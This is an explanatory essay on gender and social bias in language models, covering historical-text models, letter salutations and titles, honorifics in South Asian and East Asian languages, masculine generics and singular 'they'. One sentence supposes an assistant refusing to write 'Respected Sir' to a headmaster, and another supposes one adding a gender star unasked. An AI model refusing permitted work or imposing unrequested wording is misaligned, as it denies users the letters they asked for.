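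Talkie's developers warn that its output can offend, but they do not say how often. Kocur had two of the Polish models continue a newspaper phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one produced text in the style of a population study, with made-up statistics that contradicted each other within three lines.

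That prompt made a prejudiced answer likely, so Kocur also ran 2,577 neutral prompts through the largest model. Using a word list, he found that 320 of the continuations, about 12%, mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged three to be prejudiced. These figures imply that a little over 1% of neutral prompts led to a prejudiced statement about such a group, but with only three cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%.

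Kocur also gave five current language models his written definition of prejudice and had them judge 301 continuations. The highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. Sorting CEOs by pronoun, as GPT-4 did for BookPAGE, is much easier. AI judges are likely to disagree in a similar way about whether a reply from 1913 is sexist or merely formal.

Kocur notes that Polish print of the period was often misogynist too, but his word list does not cover gender. Covering it would require changes to his method, because most of his neutral continuations mentioned no ethnic group. Almost any story or letter about people involves gender, and Polish marks it in much of the grammar. A sexist assumption can therefore appear in a title or in who makes the tea, even when nobody has raised the subject of gender. Small models may also be inconsistent about such details. In one of Kocur's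 samples, the largest model changed its form of address partway through a speech.

The prejudice these models reproduce is useful to historians, and Kocur argues that suppressing it would make the models less valuable for research. He recommends against giving the public access to them without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie's "modern twin", trained on web pages, allows a more direct test of inherited gender bias than any of these studies provides. The two models have the same design and used the same amount of computation in training. On talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the project offers the twin for "controlled comparisons". Both models are available without post-training, so a researcher can exclude Claude's influence.

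One version of the test would use the same unfinished sentence for both models, perhaps "The doctor closed the bag and said that", and measure how strongly each favors "he" over "she":

g = ln P("he") − ln P("she")

The difference between the two models is then

Δ = g(Talkie) − g(twin)

Suppose that Talkie gave "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.03, while the twin gave them 0.45 and 0.15 (invented figures). Then g would be about 3.0 for Talkie and 1.1 for the twin. Δ would be 1.9, so Talkie's odds in favor of "he" would be almost seven times the twin's. Averaged over a few hundred sentences about different jobs, Δ would show how far the old text had shifted the model toward "he". As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a gender-bias test of the pair.

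The result would need careful interpretation because Talkie's text differs from the twin's in kind as well as age. It contains far more patents and court decisions, far fewer product reviews, and many scanning errors. A second twin trained on present-day books and newspapers would help to separate the effects of age and genre. The comparison would also have to leave out words whose meanings have changed, such as "computer", which in 1930 meant a person who did calculations.

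In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, using 866 questions based on 187 texts. Each question specifies whose answer the model should give, such as an American fashion writer's in the 1870s. Some ask how a fictional character would speak in a given situation, which depends on the manners of the time. For models whose probabilities they could inspect, they checked whether the model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie did so for 39.5% of the questions about missing text, and the twin for 18.2%. For questions that called for a new passage or a line of dialogue, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%.

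With the design held constant, training on old text made the model about twice as likely to prefer what someone of the period actually wrote. Part of this difference must come from style, since the researchers point out that modern models can favor a wrong answer simply because it sounds modern. The scores do not show how much of the rest of the difference concerns manners or women.

### When current models imitate the past

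Current assistants make the opposite mistake and sound too modern when asked to write as if in the past. In Underwood's 2025 experiments, giving GPT-4o twenty passages of period prose worked no better than giving it one, and up to a fifth of the replies from some models contained disclaimers about what people did not yet know in 1914. Experts saw four unlabeled answers to a question and picked the one they thought was authentic. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the answer from a model with further training on period prose 30% of the time, and GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time.

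Judging attitudes was harder than judging style. Three experts who rated individual answers for plausibility agreed only moderately. They had to decide, for example, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?", as the study puts it. The same question applies to sexism, and a reader today may well reject an authentic passage because its author seems too accepting of women doctors for the period.

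Models have since improved a great deal. On the writing questions in *Chronologic*, GPT-4o scored 26.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where authentic answers average about 90. Talkie scored only 32.9 after post-training, partly because it is bad at following complicated instructions. When someone asks GPT-6 to write a passage in the style of 1884, an automated judge usually dates the result within four years of 1884.

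Underwood and colleagues found, however, that the newer models tend to exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day norms. In the models' answers, characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women may become exaggeratedly pious. The researchers base this on reading the answers and give no count of pious women, so it is unclear how common they are.

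A likely explanation is that a current model has learned about the nineteenth century both from text written at the time and from later textbooks, historical romances and film reviews. The later writing emphasizes what has changed. A modern novelist might give a heroine a prayer book to show that it is 1850, while a novelist writing in 1850 had no need to signal the date and could have her complain about the coal bill. If this is right, the pious heroine comes more from present-day text than from old text, although nobody has traced her to particular training documents.

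Role-play is therefore a poor way to find out which norms a current assistant has inherited. A model asked for a Victorian husband's letter will draw on its idea of a Victorian husband, which may be more sexist than the average letter of the time and may have little to do with what the same model writes when the prompt mentions no date. For the same reason, a student who asks an assistant what Victorians thought about women's education may get too uniform an answer. Underwood and colleagues stress that people in 1876 differed from each other as much as people do today.

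The models can partly distinguish those differences. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong speakers and dates, its score on the writing questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it had been using information about who was supposed to be speaking. Models that reason before answering also picked an authentic passage over their own failed caricature between 71% and 84% of the time. But the test supplied the authentic passage, and someone who asks for a Victorian letter rarely has a real one to compare it with.

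## Salutations, titles and honorifics

A letter's salutation can convey several facts about the reader. "Dear Mrs Okafor" shows that the reader is a woman, that she is or was married, and that the writer is not on first-name terms with her. "Dear Professor Okafor" gives her rank but not her gender or marital status. "Hi Ngozi" mostly shows familiarity. *You're Mr. Lebowski, I'm the Dude* (2014), a study of address in dialogue, also covers placeholder names such as "dude" and "sweetie", which reveal more about the speaker's attitude than about the person addressed.

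Some greetings are wrong guesses. For example, a letter to Dr Sam Whitlock, a woman, opens "Dear Mr Whitlock", a mistake that one more line in the request would have prevented. "Dear Sirs", sent to a firm where women and men both work, leaves the women out even if the writer knows exactly who works there, so only different wording can fix it. Titles can also mark women for something they don't mark in men, as "Mrs" and "Miss" do with marriage. Better information doesn't fix this imbalance, because it is present even when "Mrs" is correct.

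The German parliament once marked its women members in a similar way. *Shifting social norms as a driving force for linguistic change* (2024) describes how lists of deputies in the parliament's records put "Frau" before the women's names but no "Herr" before the men's, as in "Ahrens, Baum, Frau Beer, Dr. Biedenkopf". "Frau" was polite and accurate, but by marking only the women's gender, the clerks treated men as the ordinary case.

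### "Mrs", "Miss" and "Ms"

"Mrs" and "Miss" are both short for "mistress". In eighteenth-century England "Mrs" mainly indicated social standing, and an unmarried woman who ran a business could use it. It came to indicate that a woman was married during the nineteenth century.

In November 1901 the *Springfield Sunday Republican*, a Massachusetts newspaper, proposed "Ms" for addressing a woman without knowing whether she was married. Few people took it up. In 1961 Sheila Michaels, a civil rights worker in New York, noticed "Ms" on her roommate's mail and at first thought it was a typing error. She went on to promote it because she wanted a title for a woman that did not define her by her relationship to a man. Gloria Steinem and her colleagues chose it as the name of their feminist magazine, which first appeared in 1971, but the *New York Times* did not accept it as a title in its news pages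 until 1986.

The newspaper's 1901 argument was about wrong guesses, so it would not apply to a writer who always knew whether a woman was married. Michaels's argument applies even then, because a bank has no more reason to show a woman's marital status on an envelope than a man's.

Readers and models can also act on the marital status that a title reveals. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) measured how models write about people of different marital status in South Asian languages. Married people got the highest bias scores, often because the models associated them with praise. Single people commonly came second, because of words with negative connotations. In to-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi and Bengali, the scores were 0.206 for married people and 0.173 for single people. The researchers conclude that the models praise marriage and stigmatize unmarried people,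 especially women. They did not test titles, but "Miss" in a prompt would also indicate that a woman is unmarried.

Many women prefer "Mrs". Some are proud of being married, some have used the title for forty years, and some widows regard it as a link to their husbands. "Ms" isn't fully neutral either, because some people take it as a sign that a woman is divorced or a feminist. An assistant that changes "Mrs" to "Ms" in a letter to a woman who signs herself "Mrs" has guessed her preference wrongly.

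Dropping titles altogether is not an obvious improvement either. In 1963 Mary Hamilton, a Black civil rights worker, refused to answer an Alabama prosecutor who called her "Mary" instead of "Miss Hamilton". Southern courts at the time commonly gave titles to white witnesses and withheld them from Black ones. The judge held her in contempt, and the US Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1964. "Miss" disclosed her marital status, but it mattered more to Hamilton that the title showed respect.

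Other countries dealt with the asymmetry by extending the married title to all adult women. The West German interior ministry ended official use of "Fräulein" in 1972. Italian government guidelines of 1987, by the linguist Alma Sabatini, recommended dropping "signorina". In 2012 the French prime minister's office told ministries to remove "Mademoiselle" from their forms. The association "Libérez les Mademoiselles!" challenged the instruction in court and lost. These measures don't stop a woman from calling herself "Mademoiselle", and some French actresses do so by long custom.

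All these titles still show gender. English has the gender-neutral title "Mx", but software has been slow to support it. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (2025) notes that even basic tools for splitting text into words don't handle it flexibly.

### The retreat of "Dear Sirs"

"Dear Sirs" was the standard greeting in letters to a law firm rather than to one lawyer in it. According to the Law Gazette, it had been common in legal letters for hundreds of years and dated from a time when every solicitor was a man. The first woman qualified as a solicitor in England in 1922, and the greeting stayed in use for another century.

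Individual law firms began to stop using "Dear Sirs" before the professional bodies did. Megan Gray persuaded Freshfields, a leading London firm, to drop it in 2016, according to TheNigeriaLawyer's *Outdated and inappropriate UK Law Society urges lawyers to drop Dear Sirs*. The Law Society of Ireland announced its change in October 2020 in *Law Society will stop using ‘Dear Sirs’* (2020). Clifford Chance, another large London firm, adopted gender-neutral drafting that December, according to LawFuel's *Top Law Firm’s ‘Dear Sir/Madam’ Dumped In Favour of Gender Neutral Greetings*. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the publication's readers voted against the greeting in 2021 and that a committee of Northern Ireland's Law Society discouraged it in 2023. The Law Society of England and Wales published its advice on 3 October 2025, and its suggested alternatives include "Dear colleagues"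 and "Dear counsel", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Society updates guidance on greetings to avoid gender-specific terms*.

The Law Society argues that "Dear Sirs" perpetuates an assumption that recipients of legal letters are men. Australian lawyers had made the case from their own experience in 2021, in Lawyers Weekly's *‘Dear Sirs’*. Marianne Marchesi, the founder and sole director of the firm Legalite, sometimes felt like returning letters that opened this way, because the company had no "sirs". Her colleague Lauren Kelindeman got one about every month and had started a collage of screenshots.

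Defenders can reply that the greeting is a convention addressed to a firm, which has no gender, and that writers who use it mean no offence. Marchesi herself suspected that some people think it is the proper way to address a business, and this is probably true of most writers. But Kate Denning, another of the lawyers, pointed out that the recipient cannot know whether a "Dear Sirs" is an accident, a template or a deliberate slight, and should not have to work it out. Her point seems decisive against the appeal to good intentions, and it applies equally to a letter drafted by an AI assistant, which has no intentions for the recipient to discover.

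Another objection is that the matter is trivial beside harassment or unequal pay. Kelindeman answered that people who think the change means little lose little by making it. Marchesi went further and argued that greetings like "Dear Sirs" help to sideline women for promotion and pay. She may be right, but the article offers no evidence for this claim, and the case against the greeting doesn't depend on it.

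The change met with some resistance. Gray recalled changing a document to neutral wording, but the opposing firm sent it back with "Dear Sirs" restored. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Dear Sirs language inclusion and legal culture* observes that the Law Society's new guidance also covered unconscious bias and workplace culture, but the advice on this greeting caused the loudest debate. Law Society of Ireland's *Law Society discontinues use of outdated “Dear Sirs” salutation* makes clear that the Irish society had tried to avoid such an argument by leaving the choice to each firm.

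Several of the Australian lawyers blamed precedent templates, the stock letters that firms reuse for years. Templates complicate the distinction between old and recent training text, because a lawyer who fills one in today produces a letter with a current date and an old greeting. The share of "Dear Sir" that the earlier hypothetical calculation assigned to recent letters might therefore be mostly old habit.

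"Sir" and "Madam" are still polite in many settings. Hotel staff in London use both, soldiers say "Sir" or "Ma'am" to officers, and many people in the American South grew up saying them to any older adult. In India and the Philippines they are everyday courtesies to teachers and officials. In these cases the speaker generally knows who is being addressed, whereas the objection to "Dear Sirs" concerns readers the writer has not identified. An assistant that refused to write "Respected Sir" to a headmaster in Chennai would be misapplying that objection. "Dear Sir or Madam" includes women but still assumes that every reader is either a man or a woman.

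### What assistants do with English titles

No published study seems to have counted how often current assistants open a letter with "Dear Sir", or whether they call an unfamiliar woman "Mrs", "Miss" or "Ms". *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest. It had six models play a university librarian and answer emails signed with invented names, then trained simple programs to guess from the words of each reply whether the name was a man's or a woman's. If a model treats both alike, the programs should be right about half the time.

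For five of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the programs did not do reliably better than chance. For Llama 3.1, a small open model, the best program was right 55% of the time, and "dear" was the only word that clearly distinguished replies to women from replies to men. It appeared in 66.2% of the replies to women and 48.4% of those to men.

Wang and colleagues calculate that the presence of "dear" makes a female recipient about 2,700 times more likely. That can't be right. The number comes from a statistical weight for a full unit of a rescaled word score, and one "dear" in a long email moves the score by only a fraction of a unit. With equal numbers of men and women, the percentages themselves give

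P(woman | "dear") = 0.662 / (0.662 + 0.484) ≈ 0.58

Guessing "woman" whenever "dear" appears would be correct 58% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern came either from letters in the training text or from the people who graded replies in post-training, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The sender's role apparently affected the models' replies far more than gender did. Each email stated the role, such as professor, staff member or undergraduate. From Claude's replies, a program could identify which of six roles the sender held 54% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. GPT-4o was more likely to use "dear" with professors and graduate students than with undergraduates, and less likely to use it with staff and members of the public.

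The experiment does not show which titles were chosen, because the researchers hid "Mr." and "Ms." from the programs, which could otherwise have found the answer in the greeting. They published their code and data, so someone could perhaps count the titles without generating new replies.

In *ProText*, Apple researchers Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite 640 short texts, once as journalism and once as comedy. The models changed or added a gender most often when the text identified someone by a title such as "Mrs." or by a family word such as "husband". One message referred to "Mrs. Thompson" as "they", and GPT-4o changed this to "she". Another said of "Mr. Jackson next door" that "they seem fine", and Gemini's version described a whole family of Jacksons.

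Some of these errors are debatable. "Mrs." indicates a woman, and a careful human editor who had never met Mrs. Thompson might make the same change. But the original writer had used "they" throughout, perhaps for a reason, and the model's task was only to change the style. When the original used "he" or "she", misgendering stayed below 5%. Both models are old, and the result may not hold for models in use in late 2026.

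A direct test of greetings would take little work. The tester could write, say, 50 requests for formal letters to recipients identified only by their post or firm, such as the head of an engineering firm, the manager of a nursery or a firm of solicitors. Running each request ten times, in a new conversation each time, would produce 500 letters. The tester would then count the greetings that assume a man, those that pair "Sir" with "Madam", and those that mention no gender.

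Suppose that none of the 500 opens "Dear Sir". If the model's true rate is p, and the letters are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^500

which is below 5% for any p above about 0.6%. A perfect score would therefore still allow for one "Dear Sir" in every 170 letters. Ten answers to the same request will tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

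Testing titles requires a second set of requests that give a full name and nothing more, "Helen Carter" in half of them and "David Carter" in the other half. The main measure is

M = letters to Helen with "Mrs" or "Miss" / letters to Helen with "Mrs", "Miss" or "Ms"

Any result above zero means that the model has assumed a marriage without evidence. The tester should also compare how often Helen and David get only a first name, because a model could avoid "Mrs" entirely and still address women more informally than men. The tester could add a few requests stating that Helen uses "Mrs", to check that the model follows her choice, and could also run the same requests on the version of the model from before post-training.

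There also seems to be no published test of whether assistants use "Fräulein", "Mademoiselle" or "signorina" in letters. The same method would work if some recipients were young. People used these titles for young women as well as unmarried ones, so a model might write "Madame" to a 50-year-old manager and "Mademoiselle" to a 19-year-old student.

### Respect for men and women in Hindi and Bengali

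An English writer can avoid choosing a title by writing "Dear Helen Carter". A similar choice is much harder to avoid in Hindi and Bengali, because their grammar contains honorifics, forms that mark respect for a person. A Hindi writer describing a woman as a doctor must choose between "ve chikitsak hain", which is respectful, and "vaha chikitsak hai", which is not. These pronouns are the same for men and women, so a writer can show men and women different levels of respect without using a gendered pronoun.

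*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied these forms in the opening paragraphs of about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. Most articles were about people, and a few were about gods, animals or fictional characters. GPT-4o labeled whether each article used honorifics and recorded its subject's gender, age group, fame and other attributes.

Honorifics appeared in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones, though a later passage of the paper swaps the two figures. In Hindi, the ratio of articles with honorifics to articles without them was 4.52 for men and 2.12 for women, so about 82% of the articles about men and 68% of those about women used honorifics. In Bengali, the ratios were 7.37 and 5.50, or about 88% and 85%. Malala Yousafzai, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, gets honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi.

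The women might have been younger or less admired than the men, which would lower their share without any bias. In both languages, honorifics tend to be more common for famous and older people and less common for children, foreigners and people with bad reputations. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model with all these attributes. In Hindi, the weights were 0.45 for men and −0.34 for women. The difference of 0.79 means that the odds of an honorific were e^0.79, or about 2.2, times as high for a man as for a comparable woman. Without adjustment, the figure is 2.1, so the recorded attributes explain almost none of the gap. The model did not include profession, which could still explain some of the gap because editors may show a judge more respect than a film star.

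The smaller Bengali gap is less certain, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of native speakers in only 85% of a sample of Bengali articles, compared with 93% in Hindi. If GPT-4o made more labeling mistakes for one sex, those mistakes could explain a difference of three or four points between men and women.

The researchers then asked whether language models follow the same pattern. They used 1,000 subjects according to the abstract, but 10,000 according to the methods section. Six models each wrote a paragraph about a named subject from a list of attributes such as "famous" and "female". The models also wrote a paragraph in English and translated it, and repeated both tasks with an invented character.

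| Honorific forms, named subjects | Hindi: written directly | Hindi: translated | Bengali: written directly | Bengali: translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 79.8% | 37.9% | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma | 72.9% | 49.9% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Mistral | 17.9% | 28.8% | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 92.9% | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% | 53.3% |

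If the models had simply copied Wikipedia, the columns for direct writing would sit near 78% and 87%, and every model would favor men. Neither happened. When they wrote directly about named subjects, GPT-4o, Llama and Krutrim-2, an Indian model, were readier to use honorifics for women than for men, in both languages. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen favored men in both. The differences could be large. With the other attributes held equal, Krutrim's odds of using a Hindi honorific were about eight times as high for a woman as for a man, and Qwen's were about four times as high for a man as for a woman. (The Bengali results for Llama and Qwen mean little, because those models used honorifics for nearly everybody.)

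This is good evidence against the idea that models copy their use of honorifics from Wikipedia. It is weaker evidence against copying in general, since Wikipedia is only part of their training text. In a pilot study, Mukherjee and colleagues found that newspapers overwhelmingly use honorifics, so a model that had learned more from newspapers would differ from Wikipedia while still imitating its training text. Post-training may also have raised the rate for women in some models, but nobody has compared the same model before and after.

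For named subjects, every model's translations also contained fewer honorifics than Wikipedia does in the same language. This is probably because English "she" does not indicate respect, so the models had to add it and often did not. Someone who writes a speech in English honoring a retiring headmistress and asks for a Hindi translation could therefore get the grammar that people use for a schoolgirl.

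Wikipedia's use of honorifics is not a standard of correctness. The researchers asked two native speakers of each language which form they would use for 100 of the subjects, and they chose the honorific about 81% of the time in Hindi and 91% in Bengali, slightly more often than Wikipedia. The speakers also disagreed with each other about some of the subjects. A fair test might ignore the overall rate and check only whether a model uses the same form for a man and a woman of the same age and achievements.

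### Politeness in Japanese and Korean

Japanese and Korean verbs change their endings to show politeness, and many can also show respect for the person performing the action. In Japanese, "I will study" is "benkyō suru" to a brother and "benkyō shimasu" to a colleague. Linguists have long described an expectation that women speak more politely than men, but *Is Japanese gendered language used on Twitter?* (2020) cites research in which Japanese men and women did not necessarily follow these norms.

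Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, tested whether models had learned the expectation, using ten models per language, all of the older type that fills in a missing word. They built about 4,000 sentences per language of the form "___ said, 'I will study'", using 142 Japanese and 107 Korean verbs at several levels of politeness. They scored each sentence with the measure suggested above for Talkie and its twin, but with the sign reversed, so a negative score means the model preferred a male speaker.

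The average was negative at every level, meaning that the models preferred "he". This preference was weakest when the quoted speech was informal but polite, as it might be with an acquaintance. It was strongest for the honorific form in Japanese and for formal speech with an added honorific in Korean. It was also stronger for rude speech than for polite informal speech. The models therefore associated women with everyday courtesy rather than with politeness in general, and men with both rudeness and high formality. One possible reason is that the men quoted in formal language were often officials in news reports, in which case the pattern reflects the speakers' rank as much as their manners.

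In a related result for Korean, an honorific on the narrator's verb "said", which shows respect for the speaker, was the strongest sign that the speaker was a man. Hindi Wikipedia similarly uses more honorific grammar for men.

Steinborn and colleagues also report that a detector of abusive Japanese tweets scored 0.99 out of 1 when they added a respectful note that someone had told "him" the message, and 0.20 when the note used "her". The 0.99 is hard to believe, because the detector scored only 0.40 on the original tweets, and adding the same words to both abusive and harmless tweets should not have made them easier to tell apart.

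No later study seems to have repeated the gender test on assistants that write whole replies. Recent Korean work suggests that the pattern may have changed. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of how to recognize AI-written Korean, notes that models often use a single formal register instead of the language's different speech levels. A model that did so consistently would give men and women the same verb endings, though it would also be too formal with close friends.

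Using a language model to do the counting when repeating the test could introduce errors. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that AI judges often confused two neighboring polite forms, "haeyo" and "hapsyo". These are close to the levels that Steinborn and colleagues found most and least associated with women. Adding a simple program that checked the verb endings raised agreement with human judges from 0.69 to 0.94.

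## The masculine as the default: generic words, job titles and language reform

"Dear Sirs" is a form of address, but most other masculine generics are used to refer to people without addressing them. Examples include "he" for any reader of a manual and "policemen" in a news report about a group of officers that includes women.

Unlike a stereotype, a masculine generic does not describe what women or men are like, and the two can conflict. "A nurse must wash his hands before every shift" uses the masculine for a job that most people associate with women, while "A nurse must wash her hands" follows the stereotype and contains no masculine generic. "Chairman" presents a man as the ordinary holder of the post without implying that women run meetings badly. A woman who holds the post therefore needs either a different word or a reader who knows that "chairman" is supposed to include her.

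Modern English has few masculine generics left, mainly "he" and nouns ending in "-man". French and German have thousands, because most nouns for people have a masculine and a feminine form, and the masculine plural is also the general one. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, give the example "les étudiants", which can mean male students or a mixed group. Under the traditional rule, a group of thirty women and one man is "les étudiants".

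### The case for reform

Reformers who want to replace masculine generics argue that readers take these words to refer to men, even when the writer means everyone, so women come to mind less often as students, doctors or candidates. They also argue that writers can easily avoid this because other wordings exist. If all of this is true, a writer who keeps the masculine puts women at a disadvantage for no good reason.

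The first premise has the best evidence. Doyen and Todirascu summarize a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues. Speakers of English, French and German read role nouns (nouns for a person's job or office) such as "social workers", then judged whether a sentence mentioning, say, the women in the group was a sensible continuation. English speakers followed stereotypes, taking beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German speakers followed the grammar much more, and the masculine plural led them to think of men even for jobs associated with women.

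If stereotypes alone were responsible, the French should have interpreted "beauticians" as the English did. Stereotypes differ somewhat between countries, but people in France are very unlikely to think of beauticians as men.

In a 2017 survey in France, people asked to name a celebrity named women more often when the question used both the masculine and feminine forms, or a gender-neutral noun, than when it used the masculine alone. A German study from 2001 had a similar result. Wording therefore changes who comes to mind shortly after reading it. These results don't establish whether it also changes whom a committee appoints, though a shortlist often begins with somebody thinking of names.

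Whether the third premise holds depends on the language. An English writer can use "firefighter" without extra effort. A French writer who wants to avoid the masculine "les étudiants" has to write out both forms, find a noun that covers everyone, or use punctuation that some readers dislike.

### Do words follow attitudes?

Skeptics reply that words follow attitudes more than they shape them, and British law offers a good example. An Act of 1850 provided that masculine words in statutes also covered women, unless the statute expressly said otherwise. The Reform Act of 1867 then gave the vote to "every man" who met its property conditions. In 1868 a court nevertheless rejected the claims of women in Manchester, largely because women had not voted before. Forty years later the House of Lords decided that even the gender-neutral word "persons", in a law on university elections, did not include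 women graduates.

Other evidence also fits the view that language follows social change. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", yet men hold most of the senior posts in Turkey. In the study by Garg and colleagues, the word vectors for occupations moved toward gender-neutral as women entered those occupations.

Fiction also suggests that gender-neutral words can carry a gender. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) examined words for people in two collections of novels and stories. "Person" and "people" were neutral a little more than half the time. When they were gendered, they were masculine about twice as often as feminine.

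Reformers can accept most of this. The English speakers in the 2008 experiment read neutral nouns and still took politicians to be men, so neutral wording doesn't remove stereotypes. But the French and German results show that masculine grammar adds a bias of its own. The case for rewording a job advertisement requires only that the wording affects how readers interpret it. None of these experiments tests the much larger claim that a new vocabulary would change a whole country's attitudes.

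Another complaint is that reformed words are clumsy. "Firefighter" has replaced "fireman" with little trouble, but "cow herder" is unlikely to replace "cowboy", and "freshperson" sounds like a joke. Some reformed words sound awkward only because they are unfamiliar. Swedes added the neutral pronoun "hen" to "han" (he) and "hon" (she), and it is now in the Swedish Academy's dictionary (*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, 2025). Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, cite research in which Swedish readers had no trouble with the new pronouns, although language models did.

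Some people also resent the reforms, and some institutions oppose them. The Royal Spanish Academy has argued that using the masculine for a mixed group loses no information about the people in it. That may be true of the rule, but French has much the same rule, and French readers in the 2008 experiment did lose the information that the group might include women. An applicant who puts a gender star in a letter to a traditional German employer risks resentment that could hurt the application, and an assistant that adds one without asking takes that risk on the applicant's behalf. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach* warns against imposing one language's reforms on another because speakers of each language have their own conventions and arguments about them.

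### Neutral words or visible women

English-speaking reformers have mostly chosen neutral words, such as "chairperson" for both "chairman" and "chairwoman". Many reformers of French and German have instead tried to make women visible by adding the feminine form. Grammar is the main reason. A German singular noun needs an article, and the article marks gender, so a writer can seldom avoid the question by choosing a different noun. Bartl and colleagues list the main options for a group of academics:

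| Form | German for "academics" | People the form is meant to include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine generic | Akademiker | Everyone, under the traditional rule |
| Pair | Akademikerinnen und Akademiker | Women and men |
| Capital I | AkademikerInnen | Women and men |
| Star, colon or underscore | Akademiker\*innen, Akademiker:innen, Akademiker_innen | Women, men and nonbinary people |

Supporters of visible forms argue that if readers take a supposedly neutral word to mean men, only mentioning women explicitly will correct them. The British judges' reading of "persons" as men supports this argument. Supporters of neutral forms reply that gender is usually irrelevant to the job, and that a separate word for women can make them look like a special case, as "authoress" does in English. The old lists of German deputies had this problem. A pair such as "Akademikerinnen und Akademiker" avoids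 it by naming both women and men, but leaves out people who are neither.

So no single rule suits every language. An assistant that translates "the firefighters" into German has to choose among these forms, and even a plain translation reflects a position on language reform.

### What models treat as good English

*Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was the first close test of whether models treat the English reforms as good English. It covered nine models: three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, three of Google's Flan-T5 and three of Meta's Llama. The models completed sentences such as "Casey is a ___" with one of three role nouns, for example "congressperson", "congresswoman" or "congressman". There were 52 such sets of nouns, but the GPT models were tested on only 12 because OpenAI withdrew access to the probabilities. Another 40 sentences, such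 as "Hayden left ___ computer on", called for "their", "her" or "his". Half of the 40 names were gender-neutral.

For each sentence, the researchers calculated the share of probability that went to the neutral form:

share(neutral) = P(neutral) / (P(neutral) + P(feminine) + P(masculine))

Suppose a model gives "congressperson" a probability of 0.02, "congresswoman" 0.01 and "congressman" 0.05 (invented figures). The neutral share is 0.02 / 0.08, or 25%. Dividing by the sum of the three probabilities removes the effect of other words the model might have written.

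The researchers then put different instructions before the sentences. In some, they asked for language that was "correct" or "natural", or had another quality that people cite when they argue about reform. In others, they told the model to sound progressive or conservative. In a third group, they implied a political view without naming it, for example by asking for inclusive language or telling the model to avoid "overly PC language". They tested whether the neutral share under "correct" and "natural" was closer to the progressive share or the conservative one.

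For pronouns, good English was closer to conservative English. For role nouns, the result was mixed when the instructions named a political side, perhaps because words like "firefighter" are now standard among people of all political views. When the instructions expressed a political view instead, good English was closer to conservative English in almost every comparison, for both nouns and pronouns.

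This is weaker evidence of conservative bias than it first appears, because a request for inclusive language practically asks for the neutral word, while a request for correct language doesn't mention gender. A model that ignored the word "correct" would also use neutral words at a rate far from the rate under the inclusive request. The result does show that these models did not treat neutral forms as part of correct English.

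The test also covers more than masculine generics. "Casey is a congressman" refers to one person, so choosing it is a guess about Casey's gender, and "Henry is a congressman" is probably accurate. Some of the neutral nouns are odd. Watson and colleagues left out "freshperson" because it didn't sound sensible, but they kept "cow herder", "gentleperson" and "wingperson". These nouns lower the overall neutral share, but they matter less for the comparison between instructions because each instruction was tested with the same nouns.

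Their second experiment varied how much the prompt drew attention to the choice of words. For the most developed GPT-3.5 model, their fitted regression implies a neutral share of about 30% when the role noun appeared in a sentence with no preamble. When a preamble listed "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman" as the options, without expressing a preference, the share rose to about 70%. Asking for gender-inclusive language raised it to about 80%. For Llama 3.1, listing the options raised the share from about 28% to 45%. A user could therefore ask one of these models whether "congressperson" was the better word, get a yes, and still find "congressman" in the draft.

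### Singular "they" in newer models

Watson and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated their comparison of "correct" with "conservative" on the models of late 2026. Newer studies have concentrated on singular "they". Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, distinguishes its generic use, as in "any expert worth their salt", from its specific use, as in "our lawyer and their trainees", where "their" refers to one particular person. Generic "they" is the usual replacement for the masculine generic "he". Specific "they" is the newer reform and the more disputed, partly because many nonbinary people use it as their own pronoun.

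Models have become much better at using "they" for people who ask for it. In a 2023 test that stated a person's pronouns and left a blank for the right one, earlier models filled in "they" correctly 31.0% of the time. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the test in *Do They Understand Them?* and found that GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.1%. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 24.0%, but it also scored only 21.0% for "he", so it had probably misinterpreted the task. When given a few worked examples, it scored 99.7% for "they".

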